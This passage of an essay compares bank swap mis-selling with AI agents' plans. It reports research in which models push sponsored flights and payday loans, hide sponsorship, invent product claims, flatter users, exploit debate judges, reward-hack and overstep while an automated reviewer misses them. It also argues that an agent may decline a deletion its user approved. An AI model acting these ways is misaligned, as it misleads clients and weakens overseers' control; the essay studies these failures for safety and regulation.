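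Other researchers doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers publish each stage of their training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Much of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, including the one in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. By contrast, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which later training did amplify sycophancy, though larger models and those trained in reasoning resisted it better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that people's preferences do not reward flattery uniformly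 and favour agreement most strongly in many cases where agreeing is appropriate.

The tendency to agree therefore exists, but it is less regular than a commission, and its source is disputed. The source matters mainly to people trying to remove the tendency, and little to the clinic manager. A bank could change how it paid its salesmen, but if Yang and colleagues are right, developers would have to change their data at every stage of training.

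Commission drew the salesman towards whatever earned the bank most, even against the client's own opinion, whereas a sycophantic AI is drawn towards agreeing with the client. Crestsign's Mr Parker expected a recession to bring rates down, and the salesman argued with him. A sycophantic system would probably have agreed with Mr Parker, who was right. But it would also have agreed with a director who was wrongly certain that rates would soar, and with a French mayor who wanted low payments until the election. Such an adviser does little more than make clients more confident in what they already think.

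### How persuasive AI systems are

Any pull towards approval matters more if the system argues well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each person then discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and answered again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

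The AI systems beat professional fundraisers in another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6p a person, and an AI system raised them by 21.3p.

AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

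This weakens an assumption behind disclosure, that a client who learns more is better protected. A stream of facts can persuade a client whether or not the facts are true. The effects fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, but that does little to help a client who signed a ten-year contract at the end of the conversation.

The study is limited as evidence about AI plans. The conversations were text exchanges between strangers about politics or charity, and the AI systems were instructed to persuade. An agent that proposes a database migration has no such instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that they did not test experienced salespeople, who might be more persuasive than debaters.

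### Where the two cases differ

The swap clients were easier to compensate than the clinic manager would be. Interest rates are public, so reviewers could work out refunds years later, and money could repair most of the harm, but no refund would bring back the scanned letters. If an AI system one day proposes a plan that no human expert can assess, nobody may be able to say what a better plan would have been, so any compensation would be a guess.

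In other ways the person approving a plan is better off. Mr Parker never asked his bank what "substantial" break costs meant. An AI system can answer questions like that at any hour, and someone who doesn't know what to ask can ask it for the three worst things that might happen. This helps only if the answers are honest, and the persuasion study suggests that a long exchange can win someone over without informing them.

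An AI system may also have more information about the client than a salesman did. With the company's loan agreement and accounts, it could quickly notice that a swap would outlast the loan. But better information would not have changed the outcome for Crestsign, because the salesman knew about the mismatch and proposed the swap anyway.

The most useful difference may be that people can often try out an AI's plan. A client learns what a swap costs only when rates move, which may take years, whereas the clinic could copy 50 records, look at them, and keep the old database for six months. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, many answers were about being able to limit, watch or undo what the agent did.

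A user can also get a second opinion on a plan from another company's AI system at almost no cost. But the two systems may share a mistake if they learned from similar material. Likewise, advisers who sincerely hold the same wrong belief, as the Canadian fund advisers did, cannot correct each other.

### Who checks the expert?

Legislators and courts responded to swap mis-selling by moving much of the judgement to the expert, through suitability rules, the German duty to advise and the American ability-to-repay test, rather than by requiring café owners to learn derivatives. A hopeful reading is that AI plans can be treated the same way. The manager's approval is little evidence of the plan's quality, but on this reading that hardly matters, because the approval only has to show that she wants the records moved and has the authority to order it. Whoever supplies the agent should answer for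 the quality of the plan. People already rely on doctors and engineers without being able to check their work.

However, moving the judgement to the expert worked only where someone else could check the expert. The British scheme had independent reviewers who understood hedging, and Korean inspectors had a full simulation to compare with the bank's shortened one. Few reviewers would have caught the shared mistake about American house prices.

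The reply applies only to some plans. Any competent database technician could have told the clinic about the letters, so the hopeful reading works there, provided someone pays the technician. It fails for plans beyond all human expertise, at least if the checker has to judge whether the plan is the best one. But a reviewer who could not improve on an AI system's plan might still check whether the plan's description listed everything the plan would delete, spend or make impossible to undo, just as the British reviewers could judge a bank's explanation of break costs without forecasting interest rates.

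Such a reviewer needs records, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Helping non-experts judge expert work

One approach is to add a second reviewer who doesn't hear the sales pitch. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as "consent for the blast radius of the action". The mistake may be familiar to British judges, since a customer's signature on one page can look like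 agreement to everything the bank did afterwards.

Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. The hope is that an equally capable opponent will point out errors the judge would have missed. At Crestsign, a rival adviser would have needed only to say, "Your loan ends in five years and this contract doesn't." Debate should help most with flaws like this, which are easy to see once somebody mentions them. It should help less with questions such as whether £150,000 is a fair price for a cap, where both sides could produce models that the client cannot follow.

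In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people with no expertise in the ten little-known technologies being debated. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser, in roughly the salesman's position, argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Accuracy did not improve (51% before, 49% after), even though the protocol allowed for questions.

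The gain is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately had about half the judges start with a mistaken view of the subject, which made the task harder than usual. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 46% to 65%.

AI judges would make debate practical for everyday plans, but the evidence on them is mixed. In one setting Carro and colleagues tried, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had a more encouraging result. With debate, AI judges role-playing people with particular beliefs about COVID-19 were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

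Developers could also use debate during training to weaken the pull towards approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI system proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a standard method that relies on AI feedback. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so the pull can return in another form.

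The gap between expert and judge may also widen. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, according to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Researchers also have to test debate on questions whose answers they already know, because otherwise they could not tell whether the judge was right. For a plan that no human expert can assess, they would have to assume that what worked on those questions still works.

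## Can duties of suitability and loyalty be placed on AI systems?

Firms already sell software-generated investment advice, so financial regulators have had to decide who is responsible for it. When a firm's software recommends a product, the firm generally owes the client the same duty it would owe if an employee had recommended it.

### Where the duty falls now

Robo-advisers are the oldest example. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a client fills in a questionnaire about her finances, aims and tolerance of risk, an algorithm puts her in a risk category, and the platform buys a matching portfolio of funds. American robo-advisers register with the SEC as investment advisers, which makes them fiduciaries. In 2017 SEC staff told them to consider whether their questionnaires gathered enough information and caught contradictory answers.

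The software's owner may profit from what it recommends, even though the software itself earns no commission. Many platforms put clients into funds run by an affiliated company, or hold their spare cash at below-market interest rates. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled robo-adviser clients about the cash in their portfolios, on which the group made money.

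The SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in such technology in 2023 but has since withdrawn it. According to Mondaq's *Risk #3*, examiners will probably rely on the duty of care instead, and ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its AI tool. That should catch honest errors, but a well-tested tool can still favour its owner. The SEC's examination priorities for 2027 still include conflicts of interest and whether advisers consider exit costs, according to Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026).

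SEC officials have left harder questions open. In December 2025 the director of the division that oversees advisers asked whether an AI agent might itself have to register, and who is liable when its output is wrong. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that by October 2026 he was telling advisers that official guidance might be "too limited and too late". FINRA added no new duties in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, its post on AI agents, because it intends its existing rules to apply to any technology.

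Britain's FCA said more explicitly on 24 November 2026 that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built an AI system or bought it, and that the Consumer Duty still applies. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA telling firms to "demonstrate that you understand the systems you use".

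A general-purpose chatbot that explains swaps to a café owner may fall outside these duties. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that tools giving general information instead of an individual recommendation are outside regulation, and that the boundary may eventually have to move (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The salesman who dealt with Crestsign went from giving information to making a recommendation in under an hour. A chatbot that knows a user's income and debts could do the same within a few messages.

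Only 40% of British consumers know that they have no recourse after acting on such a tool's advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA wants AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers. These might correct consumers' misunderstanding, but the disclaimer in *Crestsign* protected the bank.

### Proposals to build loyalty into the system

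Making the firm responsible settles who pays for bad advice, but several writers also want developers to design systems that are loyal from the start. Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts users first. They consider ways to encourage this, from market forces to strong regulation. Market forces would work only if customers could tell a loyal system from one that only seems loyal, but American mortgage borrowers rarely noticed what their brokers earned.

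*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) is written for organisations that already owe fiduciary duties, so existing courts and regulators could enforce its scheme. Because instructions to an AI system never cover every case, its designer must first work out the best interests of the people it serves, then give it a general aim of pursuing those interests and specific rules for particular situations. The general aim is a numerical stand-in for what people want, and it will sometimes be wrong. A specific rule, such as "never recommend a hedge that outlasts the loan", is cruder but much easier to check. Regulation Best Interest likewise combines a broad standard with a specific ban on short-term sales contests.

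In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) starts from agency law, which governs people who act for others. He points out that users may not know that an agent's developer has interests of its own. A general duty of loyalty would also spare users from writing long instructions against every possible betrayal. But he thinks applying such a duty to software is far from straightforward, and he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

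*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) puts the duty of loyalty on developers, who profit when users stay engaged. On this view, a developer breaches the duty by letting that interest shape the system, even if no user is harmed. Developers should therefore shield decisions that affect users from commercial pressure. A regulator enforcing such a duty could act on a conflict of interest before anyone lost money.

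Loyalty alone would not protect the clinic's patients if the manager ordered the agent to destroy records that the law required her to keep. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in their 2025 article on law-following AI that developers should design agents to refuse seriously illegal actions even when their principals ask for them, and that the law should place duties on the agents themselves. People would still have to enforce those duties, because fining a program would have no useful effect.

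### Giving a model a sales target

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when loyalty to customers conflicts with profit. An early example is the 2024 study "Chat Bankman-Fried", named after the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The study had models play the head of a financial firm and decide whether to use customers' assets to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so.

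*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested 23 models in ordinary sales, with each acting as a travel company's booking assistant. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the company commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

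The models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the size of the commission. A salesman pushes the expensive product because he will be paid, but these models gained nothing and were responding to a hint in their instructions. A company can change those instructions, so the problem might be easy to fix. Most models did become more favourable to the customer when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. But with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, frequently in over 90% of trials.

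In another test, the customer asked for a particular cheaper flight. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models brought up the sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. In the last test, which came closest to mis-selling, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The instructions told the model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", a condition close to a suitability rule. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus still recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials.

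*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of which were not in the original study. A keyword search counted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as promoting a payday lender in all 200 trials, but it would also have counted warnings against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but the sample was too small to support that estimate.

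When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations from the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Asking for a table takes little effort and protects the customer in much the same way as getting a second quote protects a borrower, but in both cases the person has to know to do it. The table would help less with the payday loan, where the problem is the product itself rather than its price.

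Training can also create a conflict. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models to win simulated sales. The original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. One trained version praised "high-quality materials", and another called the case silicone, which was not in the product description. Nobody had told the model to lie, though one example can't show how often this happens.

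Even without a sponsor, a model may give unsuitable advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and asked for portfolios built from 20 products. They used statistical models to find which client characteristics best predicted the recommendations. For most of the GPT models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The weight was spread more evenly across characteristics for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four.

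Ross and Lo measured this concentration by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding the squares, so a score of 1 means that a single characteristic decides everything. GPT-4o's allocations to shares scored 0.78, about what one characteristic with 88% of the weight would produce. Some Korean banks made a similar mistake when they assessed clients' appetite for risk without asking what the clients owned. Ross and Lo's study does not show that any particular portfolio was wrong, since good advisers disagree, but two savers who both say they like risk should not get nearly the same advice if only one of them can afford a loss.

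AI advisers did better at the simpler task of warning investors about fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that leading models warned about fraudulent investments more consistently than financially literate members of the public, and mostly kept to their warnings when an investor wanted to hear good news. However, the frauds had clear arithmetical signs, and the study did not include licensed advisers.

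### Suitability rules for the clinic's agent

The rules for human advisers can be turned into requirements for an agent. Suppose a clinic's old database holds 9,000 patient records and 30,000 scanned letters. The agent's check before deleting the database would show matching totals of 9,000, because the check does not count letters.

Under a suitability duty, the agent would first have to find out the manager's goals and what the clinic must not lose. In the user study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), the AI adviser ended the interview when it determined that it had enough information. A fixed list of questions would be safer, including what staff must be able to open the next morning and which files the clinic could never replace. The manager doesn't need technical knowledge to answer that doctors consult old letters every day.

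Ordinary code could then compare the file types in the old database with those the new program accepts, and report that the new program can't accept 30,000 of the files. Some evidence supports using code at this step. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) studied AI systems that review sales deals. In 31 cases, the transcript contained a claim that the deal was acceptable, although it failed a check against prices or company policy. A model reading the transcript caught two of them. When the model only extracted facts such as quantities and budget, and code checked those facts against the rules, together they caught 28. This method catches only problems that someone has thought to write a rule for.

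The agent should also offer the simpler alternative of keeping the old database for six months. If the old program costs £150 a month, this would cost £900. When it asks for approval, the agent should explain what changing course would involve as plainly as a bank should state a break cost: "Going back takes about a day now, but will be impossible once the old database is deleted."

If she approves the deletion anyway, the agent should copy the records and decline to delete the database. It must tell her what it did, because quietly skipping a step would deceive her. A technician could still delete the files after looking at them.

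Finally, the agent's supplier should keep a record, outside the agent's control, of her answers, the check results, the alternatives and every command. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) recommends logging the system's justifications and monitoring what happens to clients afterwards. The justifications are the least reliable part of such a record, because the system may write them to win approval, but an outsider can check a command or a list of file types independently.

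### Does refusal take power from the principal?

An agent that can refuse an approved plan has some power over the person it works for, and it may be wrong. The manager might know that every letter is also in a filing cabinet, which the agent could not learn from the database. People raise the same objection to lending limits.

The objection is fairly weak in the clinic's case. The manager loses some convenience but still makes the decision, since a person can carry it out. Patients would also suffer if the letters vanished, and they approved nothing, just as French residents did not sign their mayors' loans.

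The objection is much stronger if the agent refuses because of its own opinion of her interests, for example that the old program was better. One developer's judgement would then govern thousands of clinics, whereas a client whose bank turns him down can try another bank. The designer in Benthall and Shekman's account has to combine many people's interests into one aim, which may fit some of them badly. The agent should therefore refuse only when the harm is on a short published list of serious and irreversible harms. Otherwise, it should warn the user and offer a simpler alternative, leaving the choice to the person who knows the circumstances.

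An AI agent without the power to refuse a client would still not be neutral, because it could steer him for years in other ways. The FCA warns that AI agents could become "powerful gatekeepers" that influence which products people see and how they compare them, according to *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’*.

### Who would enforce the duty?

A developer could advertise an AI agent as loyal without anyone ever examining it. Crestsign knew whom to blame, but a clinic manager might never find out why the letters had gone.

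Checks also have to make disloyalty unprofitable. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model earns commission as a financial adviser. The investor can either follow its advice or pay for a second opinion, in which case the adviser earns nothing. Suppose the bad product pays £500 in commission and the sound one £100. If the investor checks one recommendation in ten at random, the adviser still earns an average of £450 from recommending the bad product and £90 from the sound one, so the checks alone do not deter bad advice. A fine imposed when a check finds bad advice would have to exceed £3,600 to deter it, unless the adviser also stood to lose from damage to its reputation.

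Inspectors can give a system a thousand invented clients in an afternoon, changing one fact at a time to see what it recommends, which they could never do with salesmen. The experiments on flights and portfolios are in effect inspections of this kind, and they found faults before anyone lost money. Similar tests would have helped Korean regulators before the index fell.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. Maier and colleagues used a second model to classify the replies, and at first they set too short a limit on its answers. The rate of sponsored recommendations then appeared to be 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. A careless or friendly inspector could have passed the system on that figure. Results also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of the new trials, while the original study implied about 71%, and Maier and colleagues suspect that the model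 had changed in between.

The FCA says that AI agents need continuous assurance, and it plans to develop a framework for them with firms and other regulators. It regulates only finance, so another body would have to inspect an agent that moves patient records.
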